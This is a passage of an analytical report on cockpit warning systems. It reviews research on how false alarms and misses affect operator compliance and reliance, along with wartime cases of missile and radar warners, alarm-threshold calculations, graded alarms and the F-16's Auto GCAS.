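Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations, which could all be true. One is interruption. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid heard 72 alarms, compared with 40 for the perfect aid and eight for the miss-prone aid, and sounds draw attention whether or not they are useful. Wickens and Colcombe found some sign of this in their experiments, where tracking with the false-alarm-prone alert was slightly worse when the alert was audible than when it was only visible.

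Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more than misses. A false alarm is annoying and obvious as soon as somebody checks it, whereas a miss may be noticed only later, or never. An operator who keeps noticing false alarms may decide that the whole system is poor and stop trusting its silence as well.

The remaining explanation is that the students were preparing for the next alarm. If they already knew the safe range and the needle's position, they could judge an alarm sooner when it came. Dixon and colleagues doubt that this worked, because this group made slower decisions than any other. But the students had good reason to try, since the false-alarm-prone aid sounded an alarm on nine trials in ten, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the start. They may therefore have looked at the gauge early because an alarm was nearly certain, rather than because they distrusted the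 silence. A crew that hears one alarm in ten hours does not have that reason to prepare.

An experiment published in 2011 by Stephen Rice and McCarley gives some support to the idea that false alarms are simply easier to notice. It found the same asymmetry as Dixon and colleagues, but the asymmetry shrank when the aid no longer presented its false alarms as explicit messages. In an earlier study by Rice, *Examining Single- and Multiple-Process Theories of Trust in Automation* (2009), participants searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55 and 100 per cent reliable. As Meyer's argument predicts, false alarms greatly reduced compliance and misses greatly reduced reliance, but false alarms also slightly reduced reliance, and misses slightly reduced compliance.

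Wiczorek and colleagues tried to make the two errors equally noticeable. Their 60 students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, a red or green cue predicted whether the digit would be there, and after each answer the students learned whether they had been right. In two groups the NPV was 90 per cent and the PPV was either 75 or 95 per cent. In the other two, the NPV and PPV values were swapped.

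Changing the PPV had a large effect on reliance, but changing the NPV had no detectable effect on compliance. Students whose red cues were right 95 per cent of the time became less ready to report the digit after a green cue, as they should have. For students whose red cues were right only 75 per cent of the time, a green cue had no significant effect on their readiness to report it, although green cues were right 90 per cent of the time in both groups. Green cues also sped up correct answers by 0.94 seconds in the first group, but by only 0.42 seconds in the second.

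Interruption cannot explain this result, because every image had a cue. A simple difference in visibility cannot explain it either, because the students received feedback on every answer. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may pay closer attention to alarms whatever the display looks like, or that they fear missing something more than they fear a false alarm. If they do fear misses more, any doubt about the system would make them reluctant to accept an indication that nothing is wrong. The chemical plant experiments suggest a similar preference, since participants who could check alarms were more willing to risk responding needlessly than ignoring a fault.

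Wiczorek and colleagues also cite a 2010 study by Gérard and Manzey in support of this idea. In that study, reliance fell by about a quarter when NPV fell from 98 to 93 per cent, while compliance fell by as much only when PPV fell from 90 to 70 per cent. This may reflect the proportional rise in errors rather than a much stronger reaction to misses. Wrong silences rose from 2 to 7 per cent of all silences, and false alarms rose from 10 to 30 per cent of all alarms, so both kinds of error became roughly three times as common.

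A green cue also differs from silence because it appears at a definite moment and conveys a prediction, whereas a cockpit warning system gives no signal for hours. With only 15 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect of NPV on compliance.

### When neither error changed behaviour

In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, a study for the US Naval Research Laboratory, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that neither misses nor false alarms had much effect. They gave each of 60 students one of four alarms with nearly the same sensitivity but different thresholds. The alarm with the lowest threshold detected 91 per cent of events and gave false alarms for 15 per cent of non-events. The one with the highest detected 67 per cent and gave false alarms for 3 per cent. The students earned points by keeping a mouse pointer inside a moving box, and a bonus if they also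 opened a second window and pressed a key when a cart there was full.

Students whose alarm missed a third of the full carts did not open the second window unprompted more often than the others, although they should have if misses reduce reliance. Students who had more false alarms did not respond to alarms more slowly or ignore more of them. All four groups answered about 97 per cent of alarms.

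Students lost very little by looking in this game. The main task earned three points a second, so a two-second look lost them six points, while a full cart was worth 100. They therefore had little reason to look less often when the system was silent, or to resent a false alarm. Zuniga and colleagues built a computer model that learned only from such rewards, and its pattern of looking closely matched the students'. They planned to increase the penalty for looking in later experiments. They also use the words "reliance" and "compliance" in the opposite senses from Meyer, which can make their account of earlier findings look like a contradiction.

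In combat aircraft, watching for threats interferes with a crew's other work much more at some times than at others. A copilot with nothing else to do can watch the hillsides with almost no disruption, but a pilot landing in dust cannot. False alarms and misses should therefore change behaviour most when the crew is busy, as they did in an eye-tracking study of student pilots by Wickens and colleagues. Those pilots detected every failure in quiet periods, whichever alert they had.

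### What the results say about trust

Dixon and colleagues caution that their results cannot show whether compliance and reliance reflect two mental processes, trust in alarms and trust in silence, or only one. A single level of trust could produce the same pattern if false alarms lowered it more than misses did.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* examines the link directly, using a statistical method that estimates whether one thing affects another through a third. False alarms affected compliance partly through trust, but the evidence suggested that misses affected reliance in some other way. People may start watching for themselves because they have worked out that they need to, whatever they feel about the system. If so, restoring a crew's trust might help its members respond to alarms faster without changing where they look while the system is silent. Particular components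 of trust played a part only among participants in a high-risk condition, which is a reason for caution about low-stakes experiments.

### Whether false alarms do more harm than misses

Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms do more harm than misses because they damage both habits instead of one. They cite two drone simulations in which false alarms disrupted the concurrent task at least as much as misses did. But their conclusion depends on conditions very different from those in a combat aircraft.

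The samples were small. Dixon and colleagues had eight students in each group and excluded one from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking, so their central comparison is between eight people and seven. A study this small can detect a large effect, like the fourfold delay in answering alarms, but it leaves the size of that effect uncertain and can easily miss a smaller one.

Errors were also very frequent. In 80 trials over 40 minutes, the false-alarm-prone aid sounded 72 times, or about once every 33 seconds. A missile warner that gives a false alarm every ten hours would take about a month of continuous flying to sound that many times. Students had no time to forget one false alarm before the next, whereas a crew may go several flights without hearing any. The effect on attention while the system is silent could therefore be much weaker in the air, although these experiments alone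 don't establish that.

The high failure rate also distorted the comparison by making misses easy to learn from. Students with the miss-prone aid encountered 32 misses and saw the correct result after every trial. In the example fleet, the system misses one launch in 10,000 hours, so most crews would never experience a miss and would know of one only from a briefing or the loss of another aircraft. Crews would have much more experience of false alarms, which could therefore be the main influence on their everyday habits until a single shootdown changed how every crew in the unit behaved.

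The largest difference is in the consequences of a miss. Students lost a little money at most. The gauge stayed in view, they had at least 18 seconds to spot a failure, and those with the miss-prone aid caught 95 per cent of the failures it missed. A helicopter crew would do far worse with under five seconds to find a small smoke trail that may be behind the aircraft. A miss-prone system that looks fairly harmless when students can correct its misses could therefore be deadly for a crew that can't.

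With a radar warning receiver, a crew has even less chance to correct a miss, because people cannot sense radar signals and modern receivers no longer play them to the crew. A pilot who distrusts the receiver's silence gains little by looking harder at its display, and can only act as if a radar might be there. The pilot might fly lower or take a longer route behind hills, which takes more fuel and time and may bring the aircraft within range of guns. To measure reliance on such a receiver, a tester would have to record the aircraft's height and route as well as the pilot's gaze.

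## Checking the predictions against military pilots and wartime use

Most participants in these experiments were students, and ignoring an alarm could not hurt any of them. There is less evidence from military pilots. The best is a simulator experiment that counted missile hits, and the rest is a small number of wartime cases with few figures.

### F-16 pilots in a simulator

Cafarelli and Hansman (2010), in *Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation*, had US Air Force F-16 pilots fly combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator with a missile warning sensor. The online copy is dated 2010, but Cafarelli's MIT thesis on the same experiment dates from 1998. The Air Force's programme office for the Common Missile Warning System paid for the work, seven years before false alarms led the Army to stop using that system in combat.

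The researchers tested three false-alarm rates and two levels of automation. As the false-alarm rate rose, the pilots trusted the sensor less, reacted to its alerts more slowly and preferred the lower level of automation. More missiles also hit their aircraft. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects, the number of pilots or the three false-alarm rates.

The slower reactions are a form of reduced compliance, also seen in the students Dixon and colleagues tested. The missile hits are the more valuable result, because laboratory studies can only suggest that a delay of a second or two would matter in the air.

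Each increase in false alarms lengthened reaction times by less than the one before, as one would expect if delay depends on the PPV. If a sensor gives 19 true alarms, the first 19 false alarms lower its PPV from 100 to 50 per cent, but the next 19 lower it only to 33 per cent. The average reaction time may also have a ceiling, because more false alarms can't raise it much once nearly all of a pilot's responses fall into the slow cluster that Getty and colleagues found. On either explanation, a modest improvement to a very bad sensor may not make crews any faster.

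Even pilots who had little trust in the sensor preferred some automation to turning it off. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of costs and benefits, and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task. A pilot can consistently distrust an alarm and want to keep it, since even an alarm with a PPV of 2 per cent was worth obeying in the invented helicopter fleet, and without one the pilot must search the sky for missiles while flying the aircraft.

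The higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested, probably because it saved time. If it released countermeasures without waiting for the pilot, the pilot's doubts could not delay them. In that case, the pilots with the most false alarms were moving towards the setting that protected them less, unless the higher level lost its advantage at high false-alarm rates, which is unclear from the abstract.

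The pilots reacted more slowly and may also have used less automation, and either could explain the extra missile hits. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing hits at a fixed level of automation. The pilots also presumably faced missiles far more often than a crew in service does, since a simulator session without any would be of little use. If so, their alarms were true more often than most alarms in service, and the experiment can't show how the same pilots would respond after months of only false alarms.

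The experiment also did not test the other half of Meyer's argument, because Cafarelli and Hansman varied false alarms but not misses. The measures they reported concern alerts and the choice of automation. The idea that fighter pilots search more for missiles after a sensor has missed one is still a prediction, based on experiments with students and simulated drones.

### Navy pilots who stopped using their receiver

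Wartime cases become public mainly through audits, medal citations and shootdowns. Nobody publishes an account of a crew that ignored a false alarm and flew home. The published cases can therefore show that a behaviour occurs in combat, but not how common it is.

The clearest case of lost trust comes from the 1991 Gulf War, when some US Navy pilots distrusted the original ALR-67 radar warning receiver so much that they stopped using it to detect threat radars. According to GAO, they relied instead on other means, which the Pentagon classified. They had some reason for distrust, because the receiver had done so badly in its operational test that the Navy cut the test short. Production continued anyway, and the Navy installed the sets in combat aircraft with the problems unsolved.

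Pilots who stop using a receiver no longer comply with its alarms or rely on its silence. The case therefore doesn't show whether the pilots stopped because the receiver gave constant false alarms or because it stayed silent while radars tracked them. GAO describes the original set's performance only as unsatisfactory, and its list of false alarms, misses and misidentifications covers prototypes of a later version.

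GAO's evidence is also second-hand. The auditors used test records and discussions with officials in Washington, and they list no interviews with pilots. They don't say how many pilots were involved or describe any consequence for an aircraft. The Pentagon generally agreed with the report, which gives the account some support.

The Navy pilots appear to have abandoned their receiver, whereas the F-16 pilots in the simulator kept a sensor they distrusted. This may be because the Navy pilots had another way to find hostile radars, while a pilot who turns off a missile warning sensor may have only eyesight left. Air traffic controllers could likewise disregard many of their alerts because they were already watching the traffic. If the Navy's classified method worked better than the receiver, abandoning the receiver was sensible, not a mistake caused by too many false alarms.

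### The withdrawal of the Common Missile Warning System

In 2005 the Army itself decided to stop using the Common Missile Warning System. It had sent 68 aircraft with the system to the Central Command area, which includes Iraq and Afghanistan: 50 Black Hawks, 13 Chinooks and five small transport aeroplanes. Live missile firings in New Mexico in October 2004 had supported this early deployment, but the main operational test had not yet taken place. The firings tested whether the sensor could detect a missile in flight and alert the flare dispenser in time, not how often it would react to harmless things over a war zone.

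The system gave false alarms so often in service that the Army stopped using it. DOT&E calls this a temporary restriction in one part of its report and a termination in another. The Army allowed its use again after giving crews more training, monitored it closely, and had the contractor speed up work on new software.

Switching off a missile warner is a drastic remedy for false alarms, because the system then misses every missile. In the invented helicopter fleet, switching it off for 10,000 hours avoids 1,000 false alarms but loses 19 true ones. If each true alarm is worth 500 units, the 19 are worth 9,500 units, so switching off is worthwhile only if each false alarm does more than 9.5 units of harm.

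A few replaceable flares, at 1 unit, are far below that. But this system released flares automatically, so repeated false alarms could leave an aircraft with none when a missile came. In the earlier example, the last flares aboard were worth about 47 units to a crew about to cross a defended valley. The Army's decision could have been right if its aircraft were running out of flares, but DOT&E doesn't say in its account whether they were.

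The system's return is harder to interpret. Training cannot reduce the number of false alarms a sensor gives, but it can teach crews where to expect them and how to set the dispenser, and perhaps that was enough to make the same equipment tolerable. However, DOT&E doesn't describe the training, and the Army was also changing the software in the same year. Between May and August 2005, the Army assessed modifications to reduce false alarms and adopted software designed for the then-current theatre.

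That software concentrated on a shorter list of threats, which may let a system reject more harmless events but risks missing missiles that are not on the list. DOT&E doesn't say how much of the improvement came from this. By the end of the 2006 fiscal year, about 500 aircraft carried the system. DOT&E judged it effective for Iraq and Afghanistan, better there than the sensor it was replacing, and substantially limited elsewhere. A commander who moved those aircraft to another war would have had to be more cautious about assuming that no warning meant no missile.

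The Army's order ended both compliance and reliance among the crews, whatever they thought of the system. The order is strong evidence that false alarms can deprive a force of its warning equipment during a war, but weak evidence of the cry-wolf effect, because the public account doesn't include whether any crew had begun to respond late or ignore alarms. The account also lacks a false-alarm rate, dates for the stop and the return, and a count of launches in between.

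### Firing on a friendly radar

A crew can also do harm by believing a warning. On 24 March 2003, about 30 miles from Najaf in Iraq, a US F-16CJ fired a radar-homing missile at an American Patriot air defence battery, damaging the battery's radar but hurting nobody. Dewitte (2003), in *U.S. F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery in friendly fire incident*, reported that the Patriot's radar had locked on to the jet first. In *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a report from the news agency AFP published by Dawn, an unnamed US defence official called the strike a mistake.

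This looks like misplaced compliance, in which a pilot acts on a wrong warning, but the official statements confirm only that the strike happened. Central Command's spokesman said at the time that the cause was still unknown, and neither news report describes the pilot's display. The receiver may have misidentified the Patriot's radar as hostile, or it may have identified the radar correctly. The pilot may also have acted on the equipment an F-16CJ carries for finding radars to attack.

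If the display was correct, the pilot may have fired in self-defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* reports that a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado the day before, killing both crew, and that another killed a US Navy pilot a week and a half later. Many allied pilots thought the Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile, according to Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles*.

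This makes the strike hard to score. A friendly radar normally causes only a nuisance alarm, but a friendly battery that is about to fire endangers the aircraft, so a warning of its radar is true. Anyone who counts every warning of a friendly radar as an error will wrongly include this one.

The choice of response also changes how good a warning has to be. Releasing flares was worthwhile at a probability of 0.2 per cent, but firing at a radar may kill people on the same side. If killing a friendly radar crew is as bad as losing the aircraft, and the shot would certainly save the aircraft from a hostile battery, then *c* equals *L* and

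*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*) = 1/2.

The pilot should then fire only if the radar is more likely than not to be a real threat. At a lower probability, turning away or jamming may still be justified. A radar warning often leaves time for a cross-check, such as asking a controller where the friendly batteries are. The news reports don't say whether the F-16 pilot had time for this or tried it.

A pilot can also discount a true warning because a friendly radar triggered it. On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command's preliminary assessment calls incorrect targeting by another US aircraft. *“Incorrect Targeting” Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the pilot ejected over water and that rescuers recovered him or her safely. If a warning receiver correctly identifies a radar as friendly, the pilot has a reason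 to ignore it, even if the friendly aircraft is attacking. Whether this happened to the F-16 pilot is unknown, because Central Command has not said what the aircraft's warning systems showed or what weapon hit it.

### Warnings that came late or not at all

Two F-16 pilots, Lieutenant Colonel William Parks and Major Michael Blea, have described what a late warning is like. On 27 March 2025 they were leaving Yemen after attacking air defences near Sanaa, the capital. The radars they had seen earlier had stopped transmitting and the guns were not firing. Then the Houthis, the armed movement that controls the area, launched missiles at them. *Life or Death Over Yemen* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) quotes Parks as saying that they had only 15 to 20 seconds of indications beforehand.

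Both pilots saw a launch. Parks turned hard towards the first missile, which passed under his left wing close enough for him to hear it. Blea watched another the whole way in and estimated that it missed the nose of his aircraft by 30 feet. Over the next 15 minutes, the Houthis fired six missiles at the pair.

The warning was late because the Houthis had little need to turn on their radar before firing. Officials who studied the campaign afterwards concluded that the Houthis combined radar-guided missiles with human observers and with cameras and heat sensors, which emit nothing for a receiver to detect. They switched on a radar only when a missile was ready. Parks told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he wondered whether the battery had kept its radar off until it was about to fire. A senior defence official admitted that the US military never fully understood how the system worked.

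Both pilots reacted at once to what they saw, so neither showed any loss of compliance. The danger was misplaced reliance on the receiver's silence. Over Yemen, silence meant only that no radar the receiver could recognise was transmitting, and a crew that assumed it was safe would have been wrong. Parks's account of how quiet it had become suggests that the pilots noticed the silence, but not that they had stopped looking. He also doesn't say which instruments gave the indications. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Former 480th EFS commander awarded Silver Star Medal*, describes the evasion without mentioning a warning receiver.

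The turns and afterburner used in the escape consumed so much fuel that both aircraft needed tankers to come towards enemy territory to meet them. The Air Force says that Parks's request for tankers prevented the probable loss of both aircraft. Responding in the same way to a false alarm at the end of a long mission would have used as much fuel when there was no threat to escape.

The citation for Parks's Bronze Star, another medal from the same deployment, also gives a rough base rate, which is rarely available. His squadron flew 9,000 hours and was engaged 22 times by missiles or anti-aircraft guns, or once every 409 hours. That is close to the one launch in 500 hours assumed for the invented helicopter fleet, although the count includes guns, so missile engagements alone were rarer. If a warning system had detected 95 per cent of those engagements and given a false alarm every ten hours,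 the crews would have heard about 21 true alarms and 900 false ones. The PPV would have been 2.3 per cent, even for a squadron whose job was to attract fire from air defences.

An F-15E crew over Iran had even less time, or none. On 3 April 2026 a missile hit their aircraft during a night attack south of Isfahan. Both crew members ejected and survived. *New Details About DUDE 44 Shootdown Emerge in First Interview of WSO* (D'Urso, 2026) describes the mission as a flight of four. President Trump said the missile was a shoulder-fired heat-seeker, according to Air Force Times' *The rescue mission that brought 2 F-15E Strike Eagle crew members home* (2026). US forces had by then flown more than 10,000 combat sorties over Iran, and this was the first crewed US aircraft confirmed lost to Iranian fire.

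Accounts of the warning conflict. The F-15E's crew reportedly told Pentagon officials that the aircraft's defensive system warned them just as the missile struck, a claim repeated in *被伊朗击落的美军飞行员首次公开讲述经历* (2026), by the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻). *The New York Times* put the warning at half a second. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *Did Sensors On Iranian Drones Help Shoot Down F-15E?*, reply that there could have been no warning, because the F-15E has no system for detecting heat-seeking missiles. TWZ's earlier article *F-15E Strike Eagle With New EPAWSS Electronic Warfare Suite* had also noted that the aircraft didn't appear to carry the necessary sensors.

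The objection is convincing about the equipment, since a radar warning receiver cannot detect a heat-seeking missile. The crew may have received a warning of something else at the same moment, or the story may have changed as it passed between officials. Either way, half a second would have left no time for a turn or for flares to work, because students with a perfect aid in Dixon and colleagues' experiment took 0.41 seconds just to press a key. A tester should count a warning that late as a miss.

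If the F-15E had no missile warner, its silence about heat-seeking missiles carried no information at all. For such a threat *H* and *F* are both zero, and the formula for the NPV reduces to

NPV = 1 − *b*.

This is the chance that no missile is there, the same as with no warning equipment aboard. It could still be very high, because launches are rare. After thousands of uneventful sorties, a crew might be tempted to rely on the warning system's silence, but these accounts don't show whether this crew did. According to Newdick and Rogoway, the pilot reportedly described a swarm of drones in the sky moments before ejecting, but that may have been after the missile struck. In any case, the crew would have had difficulty seeing the missile in time at night and with other work to do.

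Trevithick (2026) reports in *F-15EX May Finally Get Missile Warning System* that the Air Force is considering an optical missile warning system for the F-15EX, the newest version of the F-15, which has provision for one but entered service without it. The system could warn crews of heat-seeking missiles, but it would also give them false alarms. The Air Force would need to measure both its detections and its false alarms before deciding how the aircraft should respond to a warning.

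## Setting the threshold and the response that follows an alarm

Once testers know how often a warning system detects threats and gives false alarms, an engineer has to choose its threshold, and someone has to decide what an alarm will trigger. These decisions affect each other, because a threshold that works well when the aircraft releases flares automatically can work badly when a pilot has to react first.

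### The formula for the best threshold

A system should sound an alarm when responding would do more good than harm on average. This is true when the odds of a threat are greater than *c*/*L*, where, as before, *c* is the harm done by a needless response and *L* is the loss a response averts when the threat is real.

The sensor's evidence changes those odds. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely a threat is to produce it than something harmless. Multiplying the odds before the evidence, *b*/(1 − *b*), by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. The system should therefore sound an alarm when

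likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*c* / *L*).

This is the standard threshold formula of signal detection theory. Textbooks usually assign a value to each of the four outcomes. *c* is then the difference in value between a correct silence and a false alarm, and *L* is the difference between a hit and a miss.

Suppose a missile warning system has a d′ of 4.4 and examines 100 harmless objects an hour. A needless response is a loss of 1 unit, and a response to a real missile averts a loss of 500. With one launch every 500 hours, about one object in 50,000 is a missile, and the formula gives a threshold of 50,000 × 1/500, or 100. Over a defended valley with a launch every ten hours, it gives a threshold of 2. If the evidence is normally distributed, the two thresholds have these results.

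| Conditions | Likelihood ratio required | Missiles detected | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One launch in 500 hours | 100 | 88% | One in 17 hours | 3% |
| One launch in 10 hours | 2 | 98% | About one an hour | 10% |

Most alarms are false even at the best threshold, because missing a missile is so much worse than wasting a flare. But the formula for that threshold assumes that crews respond to every alarm, and they may not if they hear 30 false alarms for each true one.

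### When a person has to answer the alarm

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed a detector and its operator as a single system. They found that the system's performance depends on how the operator monitors, so the threshold designers usually choose, which gives the detector its best balance of detections and false alarms, is not the best one for the whole system. They concluded that adjusting the detector to suit the operator's workload could greatly improve performance.

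For a missile warner with manual response, the figure that matters is the share of missiles that receive a response in time:

protection = *H* × *R*,

where *H* is the share of missiles that the system detects and *R* is the share of true alarms that the crew answers in time. Lowering the threshold raises *H* but may lower *R*.

In a hypothetical example, setting A of a warning system detects 98 per cent of missiles, and crews respond in time to 70 per cent of its true alarms. Setting B of the same system detects only 90 per cent, but crews respond in time to 90 per cent of its true alarms. If the response is manual, crews therefore respond in time to 69 per cent of all missiles with A and 81 per cent with B. They would have to respond in time to 83 per cent of A's true alarms for A to match B.

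If the dispenser releases flares by itself, *R* is close to 100 per cent at either setting, and A protects against more missiles than B but also wastes more flares. For the sensor in the previous example, A would give about one false alarm an hour and B about one every ten hours. The next table shows the gains and losses for 20 launches, assuming crews respond to the same share of false alarms as true ones.

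| Setting and response | Missiles answered in time | Net gain if the 20 launches come in 10,000 hours | Net gain if they come in 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, manual | 69% | −140 units | 6,720 units |
| B, manual | 81% | 7,200 units | 8,080 units |
| A, automatic | 98% | −200 units | 9,600 units |
| B, automatic | 90% | 8,000 units | 8,980 units |

Automatic response with setting A is the best choice over the valley but the worst in ordinary flying, where its 10,000 needless releases cancel out everything it gains. Even over the valley, setting B is better if each needless release does more than about 4.4 units of harm, perhaps because flares at night show a gunner where the helicopter is.

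The helicopter may also run out of flares. If it carries enough for three responses, false alarms alone will empty the dispenser on about one in three two-hour flights at setting A, compared with about one in 870 at setting B.

*R* is the weak point in any such calculation. An engineer can measure *H* on a range without a crew, but measuring *R* requires real crews, several thresholds and enough alarms for habits to form. The F-16 simulator trial, which varied the false-alarm rate and counted missile hits, was the right kind of experiment.

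Considering the alarm and the operator together can also favour a lower threshold. Sorkin and Woods treat the operator as a second, partly independent source of evidence, and an operator with good information and time to use it can filter out false alarms. This may be why the student pilots with the traffic display did better at the lower threshold. A low threshold is therefore more suitable for a radar warning that the crew can compare with other displays than for a missile warning that leaves them under five seconds to respond.

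### Better sensors and a second sensor

A more sensitive sensor would reduce false alarms without requiring the crew to do anything differently. If engineers raised d′ from 4.4 to 5.4, setting A could still detect 98 per cent of missiles, with a false alarm about once in 24 hours instead of once an hour. But better sensors cost money, and a squadron at war can change a software setting much sooner than it can replace the sensors on every aircraft.

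Adding a second sensor and requiring both to agree also improves the evidence. Suppose each sensor detects 98 per cent of missiles and reacts to one harmless object in 100. If their errors are independent, the pair detects 96 per cent of missiles and reacts to one harmless object in 10,000, so false alarms fall from one an hour to one in 100 hours.

Requiring two sensors to agree is less effective when their false alarms are not independent. If half of the objects that trigger the first sensor also trigger the second, the pair still gives a false alarm every two hours. Two infrared sensors viewing the same burning oil well will probably both give a false alarm, so it would be better to pair an infrared sensor with an ultraviolet one. But a system that waited for the shorter-ranged ultraviolet sensor to confirm every alarm would lose the early warning that infrared gives.

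### Settings matched to the mission

In the earlier example, the best threshold over the valley was 50 times lower than in ordinary flying. A crew that could switch between two settings could use the right one in each place, and adding the switch might need only new software, like the version the Army adopted for Iraq and Afghanistan in 2005.

Such settings depend on intelligence about how often the enemy will fire. If planners believe that launches are ten times rarer than they are, the formula gives a threshold that detects 74 per cent of missiles in ordinary flying instead of 88 per cent. Overestimating the launch rate produces more false alarms. A crew may also forget to change the setting on the way into the valley. Testers have to divide a limited number of flights and missile firings among all the settings.

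### Graded alarms

A graded alarm system has two or more thresholds and shows the crew how strong the evidence is, such as with a yellow warning for a possible threat and a red alarm for a probable one. In the invented helicopter fleet, 19 of 1,019 alarms were true. Suppose a second threshold marks 15 of the true alarms and 30 of the false ones as red, and the rest as yellow. A third of the red alarms are then true, compared with 0.4 per cent of the yellow warnings. Crews who learned to ignore yellow warnings would miss four missiles, rather than the 19 they would miss if they ignored every alarm.

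Experiments suggest that people divide their responses in this way. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) summarises an experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which participants used the simulated chemical plant but could not check containers. They answered about 70 per cent of the alarms from an ordinary system with a PPV of 43 per cent. With a graded system, they answered 99 per cent of the red alarms, of which 88 per cent were true, and 31 per cent of the yellow warnings, of which 29 per cent were true.

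Other participants in that experiment could check each container. Those with ordinary alarms checked 92 per cent of those alarms. Those with graded alarms checked nearly all the yellow warnings but only 37 per cent of the red alarms, and they got more of their other work done.

The 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues added a system that divided its alerts into three grades instead of two. All three systems in the experiment flagged the same 68 of 100 containers, and 44 students decided which to repair.

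| System | Responses to red | Responses to amber | Responses to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade of alert | 38 of 68 | – | – |
| Two grades | 16 of 16 | – | 12 of 52 |
| Three grades | 16 of 16 | 12 of 18 | 1 of 34 |

Students made the fewest wrong decisions with three grades of alert and the most with one, because graded alerts led to fewer needless repairs. Graded alerts did not significantly reduce the number of faulty containers that students let through. The equivalent error in a cockpit is missing a real threat, which is more serious than responding to a false alarm.

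The students with three grades of warning had almost stopped using the yellow one. They treated yellow like green and amber much like red. If people reduce the grades to a yes or no, an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold might work as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this idea with 60 students. They compared the same three systems with an ordinary alarm whose threshold matched the boundary between yellow and amber. By itself, this stricter alarm missed more faulty containers than any other system, yet the students using it all followed it exactly and let the fewest through. Among the students whose system had three grades, 10 of 14 ignored nearly all the yellow warnings.

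A system that detects fewer faults can still lead to more repairs. The low-threshold system caught about 29 of the 30 faulty containers. If students answered 38 of its 68 alarms and could not tell which were true, they would have repaired roughly 16 of those containers. The stricter system caught only about 23, but students repaired them all.

This is the clearest experimental support for the joint argument, although the payoffs in the chemical plant already favoured a strict alarm. Three in ten containers were faulty and either error lost two points, so the formula gives a threshold of 0.7/0.3 × 1, or 2.3, somewhat higher than even the strict alarm's. The low threshold was a poor choice for the machine alone, and students who ignored its alarms were acting sensibly. In a cockpit, a miss may do hundreds of times as much harm as a false alarm, which greatly lowers the threshold the formula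 gives. The experiment therefore cannot show how far a designer should raise the threshold of a missile warner.

Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would choose a miss-prone system, because developers could be held responsible for the events it missed. They recommend three grades of alert as a compromise, since these led to better decisions than a single low threshold and still flagged weak evidence.

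Graded alarms may be less useful to somebody who is flying, because a busy pilot may not have attention to spare for an uncertain alert. In the traffic-display experiments, Wickens and Colcombe also tried an amber "maybe" alert and found no general benefit. At the higher threshold, pilots tracked slightly worse with it than with an on-off alert (average error 282, compared with 265). They responded faster with the graded alert when tracking was easy, but slower when it was hard. The test differs from a missile warning in important ways, since the grades depended on how close the other aircraft would pass and pilots could see the traffic for themselves.

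### Automatic response

An automatic response removes the crew's delay in reacting. The best-studied example in a fighter is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the aircraft's projected path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot.

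According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had already had six different ground warning systems, but warnings alone had not changed the accident rate per flight hour. Pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented could not respond. Others found the warnings came too early, and ignored them or switched them off.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) lists the designers' requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can turn the system off. If it prevented 98 per cent of crashes when switched on, but pilots switched it off on a fifth of their flights,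 it would prevent only about 78 per cent.

To find out what pilots would count as a nuisance, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Niedober and colleagues report that the results fitted a single rule well, that a recovery was acceptable if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would clear the ground.

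Earlier designers had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide because a fast, steep dive needs far more room than a shallow one. The manager of the Air Force's programme told Air Force Magazine that Auto GCAS acts with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) says it acts at 1.5 seconds. Either way, it does not act until most pilots would have pulled up themselves.

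Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots, apparently the same ones Koltai and colleagues interviewed. The pilots said they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, a manoeuvre that matched their training, and two arrowheads on the display that move together as the system prepares to act. These pilots had helped to test the system and knew its engineers, so they may have come to trust it more readily than a squadron pilot would.

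Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) reported similar views among operational F-16 pilots in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. Pilots interviewed during the first year of the study generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree, and said that an activation did not hurt their reputation. Lyons and colleagues had warned, however, that pilots might use the arrowheads to fly closer to the ground, or might count on the system to save them.

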